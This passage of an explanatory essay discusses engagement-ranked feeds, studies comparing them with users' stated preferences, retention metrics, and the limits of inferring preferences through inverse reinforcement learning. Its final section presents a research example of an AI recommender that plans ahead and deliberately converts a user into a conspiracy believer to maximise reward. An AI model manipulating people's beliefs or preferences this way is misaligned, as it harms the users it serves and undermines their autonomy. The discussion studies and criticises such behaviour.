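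Users can also respond to the ranking by skipping things they would enjoy. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, extends the model of Kleinberg and colleagues to include this behaviour. A user's deliberate side decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive side decides for how long. In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer who distracts her and whose songs keep her listening for longer.

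Suppose a spell of calm music is worth 10 to her and the singer is worth 8. If she refuses the singer, she loses 8 now and gains 2 on each later recommendation, once the algorithm has learned. When too many other users prefer the singer for mild reluctance to work, refusing pays only if her horizon, roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, is longer than

10/(10 − 8) = 5

If her horizon is shorter, she accepts the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending him. She needs a longer horizon to get rid of a distraction she values more. If the singer were worth 9 to her, for example, her horizon would have to be more than 10.

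A "not interested" button makes this easier, because she can make her preference clear without refusing the singer every time. If pressing it takes her 1 unit of effort and the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what everything is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how they behave, so real users may find this harder.

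### Whose utility is it?

Kleinberg and colleagues say openly that they treat the deliberate side's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and her impulses as an obstacle. In the second phase of a visit, the items appeal to her impulsive side, but the formula gives that appeal no value. This matters a great deal for the results. Suppose each of those items also gives her an enjoyment *e* that counts towards her welfare:

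welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) + (*e* − *W*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

On the feed with *p* = 2/3, her welfare is 2 if *e* is 0, as in the original model. If *e* is 1, it is 4, the same as on the starting feed, and if *e* is 1.5, it is 5. Moreishness therefore harms her only if the extra viewing is worth less to her than what she gives up for it. A hedonist would want to measure *e* before calling her extra viewing a loss, and economists who doubt that the far-sighted self is always wiser could object to setting *e* to zero. But she watches four items whatever *e* is, so the company still can't tell from the length of her session whether the extra two were good for her.

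The deliberate side can also be wrong. If the health videos she values at 3 contain bad advice, a feed that interests her for longer may harm her more, even though it is an improvement under the model's assumptions.

Some psychologists reject the division into two sides. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a paper on predicting which social media sessions people will regret, describes self-control as the result of a single momentary calculation in which a person weighs the expected reward, the effort required and what she would give up. On this account, she keeps watching because, at that moment, another clip seems worth more than getting up. Kleinberg and colleagues say their formulas don't rely on the psychology usually associated with two systems, so the formulas could still describe how long she stays. But if she makes both decisions in the same way, calling one of them deliberate is no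 longer a reason to count it and ignore the other.

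## What do studies find when engagement is set beside what users say they want?

If engagement reveals what users want, they should prefer the posts that an engagement-ranked feed picks for them to the posts they would have seen without it. Researchers have tested this, mainly on Twitter (now X), by showing people both sets of posts and asking what they prefer.

### The Twitter audit

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked users how each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet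 made them feel, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it when they used Twitter.

The table gives the differences between the two feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings usually vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would put the average tweet from the engagement feed above 68 per cent of those from the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.06 would put it above 52 per cent.

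| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of her own opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

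Users liked the engagement feed slightly better overall than the chronological feed, but they liked its political tweets less. Those tweets were also much angrier.

Behaviour favoured the engagement feed by a wider margin than the survey answers did. In 2016 Twitter began keeping a group of users on a chronological feed, and they saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. That figure comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop of 18 people from platforms and universities. The ranking looks like a triumph if judged only by use, but like a small improvement with a problem in its political content if judged by the survey answers.

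A hedonist can't tell from the table whether readers were better off, because they felt both more anger and more happiness. She would need to know how much each feeling matters and how long it lasts, but the survey recorded only the reaction to each tweet.

The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They had to consider every tweet, when normally they would scroll past many. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. X has changed its ranking since 2023, so the exact numbers apply to an older feed.

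### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the reader wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. A reader who wanted seven of her twenty tweets, was indifferent to six and rejected seven would see the seven she wanted and three of the six she was indifferent to.

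This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and therefore fewer attacks on her own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. Readers' feelings about their opponents afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

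People who get what they say they want may therefore hear less from those they disagree with. For a preference-satisfaction theorist, this need not be bad for the reader, but an objective-list theorist who values knowledge might think it is. Whether or not the feed serves the reader, it may also harm other people if a country becomes harder to govern when its citizens hear only their own side.

When a user liked several tweets equally, the researchers tried ranking those without hostility first, instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side. The method applies a social goal only where users are indifferent, so they lose little, but someone else has to choose the goal.

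The third feed was chosen from only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement, so it could not include much civil disagreement even if readers would have welcomed it. A platform can choose from thousands of posts and might get a different result.

### Snap decisions as training data

People may react before they think and so engage with posts they would rather not see. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to prejudice. Snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than slow ones, so an algorithm trained on snap decisions may learn biases that users do not endorse.

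Researchers audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. One ranked friends' posts in the News Feed, where people react fairly automatically. The other suggested new friends under "People You May Know", where people choose more deliberately. The News Feed was less likely to show white users posts by their Black friends, and less likely to show Muslim users posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

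This is what they expected, but the two algorithms differ in more than how quickly people respond to them. One suggests friends and the other ranks friends' posts, and they learn from different data. An experiment could vary only the speed of the decision. In July 2025 Agan and her co-authors registered online laboratory experiments to test the idea.

Politics seems to work differently from race and religion. On Facebook, ranking by stated preference reduced bias towards a user's own racial or religious group, whereas in the Twitter audit it seemed to increase bias towards their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as by reflex. If so, slowing people down will not make them want to hear from their opponents.

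Agan and colleagues call the slower decisions "preferences". According to a summary by BFI, an economics institute at the University of Chicago, this is shorthand, since nobody can know for certain what someone truly wants. The audit gives evidence that fast and slow choices train different algorithms. Showing that the slow choices are a better guide to welfare takes a further argument. That argument is easy to make when the fast choices are prejudiced, because most people would be ashamed of them, but harder when the fast choice is to watch late-night comedy clips.

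### Values and replies

For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. Instead of asking about individual posts, they asked how much each person cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and protecting nature. They then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from accounts those people followed.

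The researchers compared the order in which a person ranked the values with the order in which they appeared in posts. A score of 1 means that the orders match, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. Posts from followed accounts scored 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. But the values that X's ranking promoted from among those posts scored −0.15. The researchers also calculated scores for what people did with posts:

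| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| What the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| What users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| What users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| What users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People repost things they agree with, but they often reply to argue. X's code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like, so Epstein and colleagues suspect a loop in which a user argues with a post she dislikes, the system shows her more posts like it, and she argues with those too. Democrats may be more exposed to this loop because more of the popular posts on X express Republican values.

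The loop is still a hypothesis. The figures for individual behaviour come from only 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. A repeat of the study also found the ranking very slightly aligned with Republicans' values, whereas the original found it slightly opposed to them. And a post that expresses a value isn't necessarily good for someone who holds it. For example, a keen conservationist may be miserable after ten posts about deforestation.

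If the explanation is right, replies can be misleading about what people want to see even when people write them thoughtfully. Someone may spend ten minutes composing a reply to a post she finds cruel because she thinks somebody should object. Her reply is deliberate, and a commitment in Sen's sense, but it is very poor evidence that she wants more cruel posts.

### Six months with a different feed

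Neither audit changed what anyone saw from day to day. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, did change it, for six months around the American presidential election of 2024. Their browser extension altered the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for people using those sites on a computer. The final sample contained 9,386 people, whom the researchers had assigned at random to keep their normal feeds or get one of five others:

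- One promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with posts that both sides would probably find valuable.
- The last added news from 95 credible outlets.

On average across the five feeds, participants spent 19 more seconds a day on X, 22 fewer on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit. The gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Their answers to four questions about recent experiences on social media became slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers detected no change in well-being.

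If time spent measures preference, users preferred the new feeds on X and the old ones on Facebook. The survey about experiences covered all the platforms together, so it can't show whether the people who spent longer on X enjoyed it less, but it doesn't support the idea that X had become more pleasant. The results also count against the common assumption that any change to a feed for the public good must reduce engagement, since X's own ranking was evidently not keeping these users on the platform as long as it could have.

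The feed with added news reduced political hostility but had the largest negative effect on experiences, at −0.068. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests one possible reason, that reading more about the other side is "just kind of a downer". The team also had little chance to test its feeds on users beforehand. A hedonist would say the worse experiences left readers worse off. Someone who thinks that understanding the world is good for a person might accept them if participants had learned more, but the extra news did not measurably improve what they knew.

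The failure to find an effect on well-being is only weak evidence that ranking does no harm. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking seldom shift well-being or general satisfaction enough for a typical experiment to detect. A feed is a small part of most people's lives, and the researchers here couldn't alter what participants saw on their phones. A company that rejected only the changes that measurably lowered well-being would reject almost none.

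Two other experiments on X also had mixed results. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a system that finds posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes and moves them within the feed. Ten days of seeing fewer such posts narrowed the gap in feelings between the parties by about two points, and people liked and shared as much as before. Gauthier and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) switched users between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds and found mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, but none on hostility between parties.

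### What a company could count instead

A platform that distrusts raw engagement can collect people's answers, or look for actions that reflect what they want better than watch time does. Every proposal gives authority to some particular choice or judgement:

| Proposal | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Survey about a post | A judgement about one item, made just after seeing it |
| Survey about coming back | A forecast or intention about future use |
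| Long-run retention | The decision to open the app again, weeks or months later |
| Separating impulsive from deliberate use | Only the part of a person's return visits that a lasting benefit seems to explain |
| Controls and time limits | A choice about what the app may offer later |
| Preferences in words | A description of what she wants, usually made before she sees the options |

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used some form of survey about posts, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. Surveys can provide information that likes don't. Someone who likes a picture of a singer at an awards ceremony may care about the singer, the ceremony or the dress, and a company can ask which. It can also survey a random sample of users, whereas a small minority of users accounts for most likes and comments.

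What users say they like can contradict what they engage with. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Cunningham and colleagues cite this along with internal Facebook research in which users rated whether posts were good or bad for the world, and posts with very wide reach scored worse than average. But those ratings are about everyone's welfare, and a user could enjoy a post that she thinks is bad for the world.

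Few people answer surveys, so a company has to predict what everyone else would have said. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, which accounts for only 4 per cent of the variation in answers. Predictions this weak can still be useful because a feed picks only a few posts from thousands. If it showed only the 1 per cent of posts with the highest predicted scores, and the scores followed a bell curve, users' answers about those posts would average about half a standard deviation above their answers about posts in general. That improvement is larger than most of the effects in this section. The predictions are less accurate for some topics and users, so the benefit would be uneven.

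People may also give answers that make them look good or that they think the researcher wants. This is a serious worry about questions such as "Do you want more documentaries?", but it seems a poor explanation of the Twitter audit. Participants there rejected their opponents' tweets, when the flattering answer would have been to welcome other points of view. Philosophical doubts about what such answers measure, including Bernheim's, apply even to people who answer honestly.

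In 2025, researchers at Meta proposed a different measure, Retentive Relevance, which asks users whether they intend to come back for more content like what they are seeing. The answers predicted whether people returned the next day better than engagement or other surveys did. The question is therefore useful to a company that wants people to return. As evidence of welfare, it has the same weakness as returning does, because people can expect to come back to something that harms them, as smokers do with cigarettes.

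### Who comes back

Retention measures what the workshop called "the active choice to use the platform", for instance by counting the days a month someone opens the app. Measured over a long enough period, it can reverse the result of an ordinary A/B test. Facebook once removed several quality measures, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. The group was seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts after a month, but was less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks but had recovered and started to grow after three months. Companies usually decide whether to launch a feature after a week or two, when either experiment would have misled them.

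Engineers therefore try to train ranking systems directly on retention, meaning whether users come back. This signal is infrequent and delayed, and it doesn't show which post in a session brought the user back. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu, Xue et al., 2024) treats a return as an estimate of how satisfied the user was at the end of her last session, and divides the credit among the items she saw. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses revisits to content, which are more frequent, as a stand-in for retention. In a test on 24 million Pinterest users, a system that took account of these revisits improved long-term retention.

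Both methods can succeed as engineering even if people come back for bad reasons. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that users may return out of "habit, compulsion, or lack of alternatives". If they return for lack of alternatives, they might do so more often as their other options get worse.

Agarwal and colleagues try to remove the impulsive part. They assume that everything a person sees raises the rate at which she returns, in two ways. Gratification brings her back soon and then wears off, while real usefulness keeps bringing her back for a long time. In simplified form, *t* days after she sees an item,

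extra visits per day = *a* × 2^(−*t*/*S*) + *b* × 2^(−*t*/*L*)

where *a* is the impulsive pull, which halves every *S* days, and *b* is the useful part, which halves every *L* days. Suppose that a gossip clip has only an impulsive pull, of 4, and that it halves every three hours. A language lesson has only a useful part, of 0.2, which halves every week. Straight after the session, the clip has twenty times the effect. A day later its effect is down to about 0.02, while the lesson's is still 0.18. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if people behave like this, a company with enough data on return times can estimate the two parts separately, and they test the method on simulated users.

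The method depends on impulses being short-lived. If someone has checked the same app every morning for years and no longer knows why, that habit fades as slowly as any benefit, so the model would count it as usefulness.

### Choosing tomorrow's menu

Users who mute a word, unfollow an account or ask to see fewer posts of some kind are choosing what the app will show them later. The workshop found that often few people use such controls, but when they do, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality. Low use is hard to interpret, since people may be content, may not have found the control, or may have tried it and noticed no difference.

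Time limits are the plainest example. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave a randomly chosen group of them an app for capping their daily use of other apps. Access to the limits reduced their time on social media, browsers and YouTube by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to set any. Someone who sets a limit chooses to have fewer options tomorrow, which is hard to explain if she expects to choose then what she now thinks best. This is good evidence that many people want to use these apps less than they expect to. But the choice of a limit, like the viewer's twenty-minute timer, conflicts with what the same people do later, and giving it priority requires one of the arguments that Bernheim and Rangel considered.

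### Saying it in words

A user could also tell the company what she wants. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a recommender that combines written requests, such as a wish for less celebrity news, with engagement signals. Having a language model judge every item against every request would be too slow, so the system converts each request into a list of numbers once and compares that list with the items. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), a language model instead looks at pairs of options and suggests general tastes that could explain choosing either one, such as a liking for irreverent humour. The user can then correct the tastes that the system attributes to her, which makes its predictions more accurate.

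Cruz and colleagues compared predictions based on a written description of someone's tastes with those from collaborative filtering, the standard method of recommending things that people with similar histories have chosen. For users with little history, predictions from text were substantially better. As histories grew longer, text remained competitive, and combining the methods worked best. A short table of features that a language model extracted from the text kept most of its predictive value, so a person could in principle read and check what the system relied on.

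However, recommenders that already have plenty of ratings often gain little from written reviews, and some predict just as accurately after researchers remove or scramble the reviews.

Even an excellent result here would show only that the system predicts what the viewer will watch, not that watching it is good for her. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, make this complaint about recommenders in general, which predict clicks in the hope of identifying preferences. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, go further and dispute the usual justification of recommenders, that they make people better off by satisfying their preferences. A user can write "I watch these, and I wish I didn't", which no click expresses, but a test of accuracy doesn't measure this advantage of words.

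A user may not yet know what she wants. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people often form their preferences during a conversation with an AI assistant, and that the assistant should help them do so. Someone who has never bought a tent, for example, has no view on pole materials until she learns why they matter. The paper's model assumes that a user forms an opinion about a feature after a single action by the assistant, though the paper acknowledges that real people may need several examples or change their minds. It measures success by whether the user ends up with the item that was right for her all along, which can be specified in advance in a simulation. Nobody knows the right item in advance for a real person, and an assistant that helps form her preferences has a good deal of influence over which item she ends up with.

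Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*. They propose algorithms as "thought partners" that help people reach considered judgements, so that a policymaker needn't choose between accepting everyone's mistakes and steering everyone towards the same behaviour. Whether viewers would then be thinking for themselves depends on what the company has trained the algorithm to do.

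### When the measure becomes the target

All these measures may get worse once a company ranks by them, because creators can then write posts to score well on them. Suppose that a user's survey answer is the sum of what a post is worth to her and how clever she feels for having liked it. A gardening tip scores 7 + 0 and an insult to her football team scores 2 − 1, so the survey ranks them correctly. Then a creator who has learned what the ranking rewards posts "What highly intelligent people read before breakfast". It scores 2 + 6 and goes to the top, although it is worth no more to her than the insult.

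Creators in the model by Immorlica and colleagues respond to engagement in the same way, so this is no reason to go back to clicks. Some measures are easier to exploit than others. Anyone can organise a hundred friends to like a post or report a rival's, but a survey is harder to influence when the company picks the respondents at random. A company can also keep a few questions out of its ranking and use them only as a check. If the answers that feed the ranking keep improving while the others don't, its engineers have probably found a better way to get good answers without improving the feed.

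## Can a learning system recover people's objectives from behaviour alone?

Engineers who rank a feed by clicks or survey answers have decided in advance what counts as success. They could instead build a system that infers what a person wants from her behaviour and then helps her get it. Computer scientists call the inference step *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a program learns to collect the most reward. In the inverse problem, the program is given behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense.

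Suppose a woman spends one evening on the dull introduction to a language course so that she can start the lessons the next evening. A system that looked at each evening separately would infer that she enjoys dull introductions. Inverse reinforcement learning takes account of what an action leads to. If the introduction is worth −1 to her, the next evening's lesson is worth 5, and she multiplies the value of anything a day away by 0.95, then starting the course is worth −1 + 0.95 × 5 = 3.75. She therefore prefers it to a comedy worth 2.

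The system has to infer her rewards from her choice, but other rewards would explain that choice equally well. For example, she would do the same if the introduction were worth 3.75 and the lesson were worth nothing. Engineers could test which explanation is right by offering her the lessons without the introduction. This kind of ambiguity shrinks as they observe her in more varied situations.

People also make mistakes, so the engineers need a model of error. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes the usual ones. The simplest assumes that people always choose optimally. Another, *Boltzmann rationality*, assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value), where the value includes later rewards. If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the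 better option.

### Learning from comparisons

With only two options and nothing to follow, Boltzmann rationality reduces to a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two options. In *reward modelling*, engineers show people many pairs of options, record which one they pick from each pair, and use the formula to find the rewards that best fit those choices.

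If β is 1 and a user picks a gardening tip over an insult to her football team 73 times out of 100, the formula implies that the tip's reward is 1 higher than the insult's. If she also picks a chess lecture over the tip 88 times out of 100, the lecture's reward is 2 higher than the tip's. The lecture's reward is therefore 3 higher than the insult's, so she should pick the lecture over the insult about 95 times out of 100. The engineers can check whether that prediction is right.

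Both methods are revealed-preference theory with a model of error added. Like Afriat's theorem, both involve finding numbers that explain a record of choices, but they allow for contradictions. The 27 times she picked the insult would violate a strict consistency axiom, but the formula treats them as errors. Her choices can even be circular. If she picks the tip over the insult, the insult over the lecture and the lecture over the tip, each 73 times out of 100, the best fit gives all three the same reward and attributes the pattern to chance. An engineer who didn't check how well those rewards fit her choices would conclude that she doesn't mind which she sees.

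The formula assumes that errors are random and that people make fewer of them when more is at stake, so it always counts the rarer of two choices as the mistake. If a viewer means to stop after twenty minutes but gives in to autoplay on three nights out of four, the formula will assign a higher reward to watching longer and count the night she stopped as the mistake.

### The same behaviour, the opposite wish

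Since nobody knows exactly how people go wrong, it would be convenient to learn that from their behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's rewards into actions, including all her biases. If R is her reward function, p her planner and π a complete description of what she would do in every situation, the system needs a pair that satisfies

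p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann let the system know π perfectly from the start, so any difficulty that remains can't come from a shortage of data.

Their first step is to show that *every* reward function fits. Pick any R at all, and pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and does π regardless. The second step is to take a pair that fits and reverse it. Change the sign of every reward, and replace the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever rewards it is given. The two changes cancel out:

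(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Someone who pursues a goal well therefore behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal badly.

The viewer who sets a timer for twenty minutes in the morning and watches for sixty at night shows how this works. All five of these explanations fit what she does:

| What she wants | How she chooses in the morning | How she chooses at night |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty minutes | Well | Badly |
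| Sixty minutes | Badly | Well |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine | By the same routine |
| Whatever she does at the time | Well | Well |
| The opposite of whatever she does at the time | Badly | Badly |

The second row reverses the first. It is also a respectable theory, since Bernheim described such an account, in which the mistake is worrying too much about the future. The fourth row is the claim that people want whatever they do, and the fifth is its reverse.

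When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest (Occam's razor). Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. Running the planner on the rewards in any pair that fits produces her behaviour, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last three rows add little more than a line or two of code to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. Reversing a pair adds only a couple of minus signs, so simplicity can't separate the first row from the second either.

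A realistic account of a whole person would probably be much longer, because it would have to say which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account would be longer, but they don't prove it. If they are right, a system that prefers simple explanations will favour bad ones, including the theory that people want whatever they do.

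The result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation.

### What breaks the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that engineers have to add *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Observation alone can't supply them. Engineers make one such assumption when they take β in the Bradley-Terry formula to be positive. If β were −1 and the signs of the rewards were reversed, the gardening tip would still win 73 times out of 100, but it would be the post she likes less. Nobody believes that, because we know from outside the log that people don't usually aim for what they dislike.

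A positive β rules out the fifth row of the table, but it doesn't distinguish the first two, because she chooses well half the time in both. To tell them apart, an engineer has to specify *when* she chooses well. He might assume that people are reliable when they are rested, or when they know what time it is. Bernheim's test for mistakes would be an assumption of this sort.

An engineer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls his bet. If she judged her chances from the cards, she expected to win, so she wants the money. If she judged them from his confidence, she expected to lose, so she wants to flatter him by letting him win. These opposite aims lead to the same call, but an observer who could follow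 her reasoning would know which was hers. To follow a human's reasoning, the observer would first have to know what her brain activity represented.

People often agree about one another's aims and mistakes from behaviour, which may seem to contradict the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. If so, engineers could try to identify those assumptions and build them into a learning system. But while people tend to agree that Alice would rather win than lose, they still reasonably disagree about the viewer's evening.

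### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

Roughly correct assumptions about error may not yield roughly correct rewards. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate identified which departures from the standard models are harmless. Their 2024 paper measures how much the other departures can distort the inferred rewards, on a scale from 0 (every course of action is ranked correctly) to 1 (the ranking is completely reversed).

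Getting β wrong does not change the ranking of the options. An erratic person with strong preferences produces the same choice percentages as a steady person with mild ones, and both rank the options in the same order. But Skalse and Abate prove that if the system's discount factor differs at all from the person's, nobody can guarantee an error below 0.5.

The language course helps to explain this result. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour because you can add a kind of loan, a reward that is taken back with interest later, without changing what the person does. Suppose a reward function gives the woman an extra reward of 950 for starting the course and subtracts 1,000 the next day, whatever she does then. If her discount factor is 0.95, the loan is worth 950 − 0.95 × 1,000 = 0 to her, so a system that assumes 0.95 treats the reward functions with and without the loan as equivalent.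 But if her discount factor is really 0.94, the loan is worth 10, twice as much as the lesson. Because the loan can be any size, a tiny error in the discount factor can have an enormous effect.

The same holds for small errors about what actions lead to, such as how likely the introduction is to unlock the lessons. A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies this error, and Skalse and Abate note that its consequences can be catastrophic. A system that makes this error could infer that a subscriber dislikes thousands of films that Netflix never showed her.

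These results concern the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee of accuracy, but they don't show that every slightly wrong model gives a terrible answer. Few people's rewards contain loans of 950, and an engineer could exclude such reward functions from the start if he were sure that the true one was not among them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that some models are safer than others. The assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates no errors, while Boltzmann rationality tolerates several kinds. Boltzmann rationality also leaves little ambiguity about the rewards, as long as engineers use them in the setting where they collected the data. That condition fails when a company learns what people want from one version of its app and then redesigns the app.

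### Inferring what people have in mind

In their paper on clicks and preferences, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that computer scientists should treat behaviour as evidence about mental states, and not only as something to predict. They compare behavioural data to sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long each sound takes to return, but the commander can't turn that time into a distance without knowing the speed of sound in water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Kleinberg and colleagues think that interpreting clicks requires psychology in the same way that interpreting sonar requires physics, although clicks seem to need no such conversion. Without the psychology, more data only makes a company better at predicting the next click.

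Kleinberg and colleagues' best example comes from medicine. Developers usually automate X-ray reading by training a system to predict what radiologists wrote. But studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, so the system learns to reproduce the errors caused by tiredness along with the radiologists' expertise. Kleinberg and colleagues know of no medical system that corrects for this, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. If they did, a system could estimate what the radiologist would have written when rested.

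Doctors who read X-rays can often find out later what was wrong with the patient, which gives them a reason to trust a fresh judgement over a tired one. Nothing comparable shows that a viewer's rested choice is better than her tired one. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the more deliberate choice as the better one, an assumption also built into the model of moreishness. This normative assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't come from psychology.

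Kleinberg and colleagues suggest two practical steps. A company can compare signals that differ in how automatic they are. If people click on a certain kind of post but rarely read it to the end, the clicks are probably impulsive. The company can also survey a small sample of users and predict everyone else's answers, as some platforms already do. Neither step fully recovers people's objectives, because even the most deliberate signal is partly automatic. Suppose that clicks favour a user's own racial group by 30 per cent and comments, which take more thought, by 20 per cent. A fully deliberate choice might show a bias of 15 per cent or none at all, and the company can't tell which without a mathematical model of how the bias shrinks as choices become more deliberate. Kleinberg and colleagues say that psychologists seldom produce models that precise.

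Some recent systems infer mental states. *MindZero* (2026) builds on a method that estimates a user's beliefs and goals together by calculating how likely her actions would be under each combination. This could help with mistakes like Norma's over the boxes of fruit. But the calculation requires a model of how people plan, so using the method still means choosing between the first two rows of the table.

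### When the system changes what people want

All of this assumes that a person has fixed objectives, but she may discover what she likes only by trying things, and a recommender largely decides what she tries. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models people who learn their tastes from what they consume. In the model, they learn these tastes only if their experience is varied enough. If an app always serves cookery clips with travel clips, a viewer may never find out which of the two she enjoys, and the company can't work it out from her viewing either.

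A system can also change her tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Conspiracy theories turn him into a believer, and he goes back to normal when the system does nothing. His reward for each action depends on his state of mind:

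| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system adds up rewards as Bob feels them at the time. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because the natural Bob hates it. Every later one earns 100, because by then a believer is judging it. The totals are:

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
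|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him. At every step it is satisfying, or investing in, the preferences he reveals. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time have much the same objective, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that if success means satisfying the preferences people express, we cannot distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has shaped what people want.

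One possible remedy is to judge everything by Bob's original preferences, which protects him if the system learns them early enough. But if the system first meets him as a believer, it will keep him one, and if he stops believing by chance, it will convert him again. Retraining the system on his latest preferences may not help, because a believer will say he wants to stay as he is.

Planning fewer steps ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem either. A system that looks only two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. But clickbait attracts clicks today and reduces trust later, so systems that don't look ahead are the most likely to promote it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

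They compare eight objectives and find that each can either reward influence people wouldn't want or make the system too cautious to be useful. The most careful one lets the system act only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as doing nothing. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's rule that x ranks above y only if y is never chosen over x in any choice that counts. This objective protects Bob, but it also rules out any help that even one version of a person would object to.

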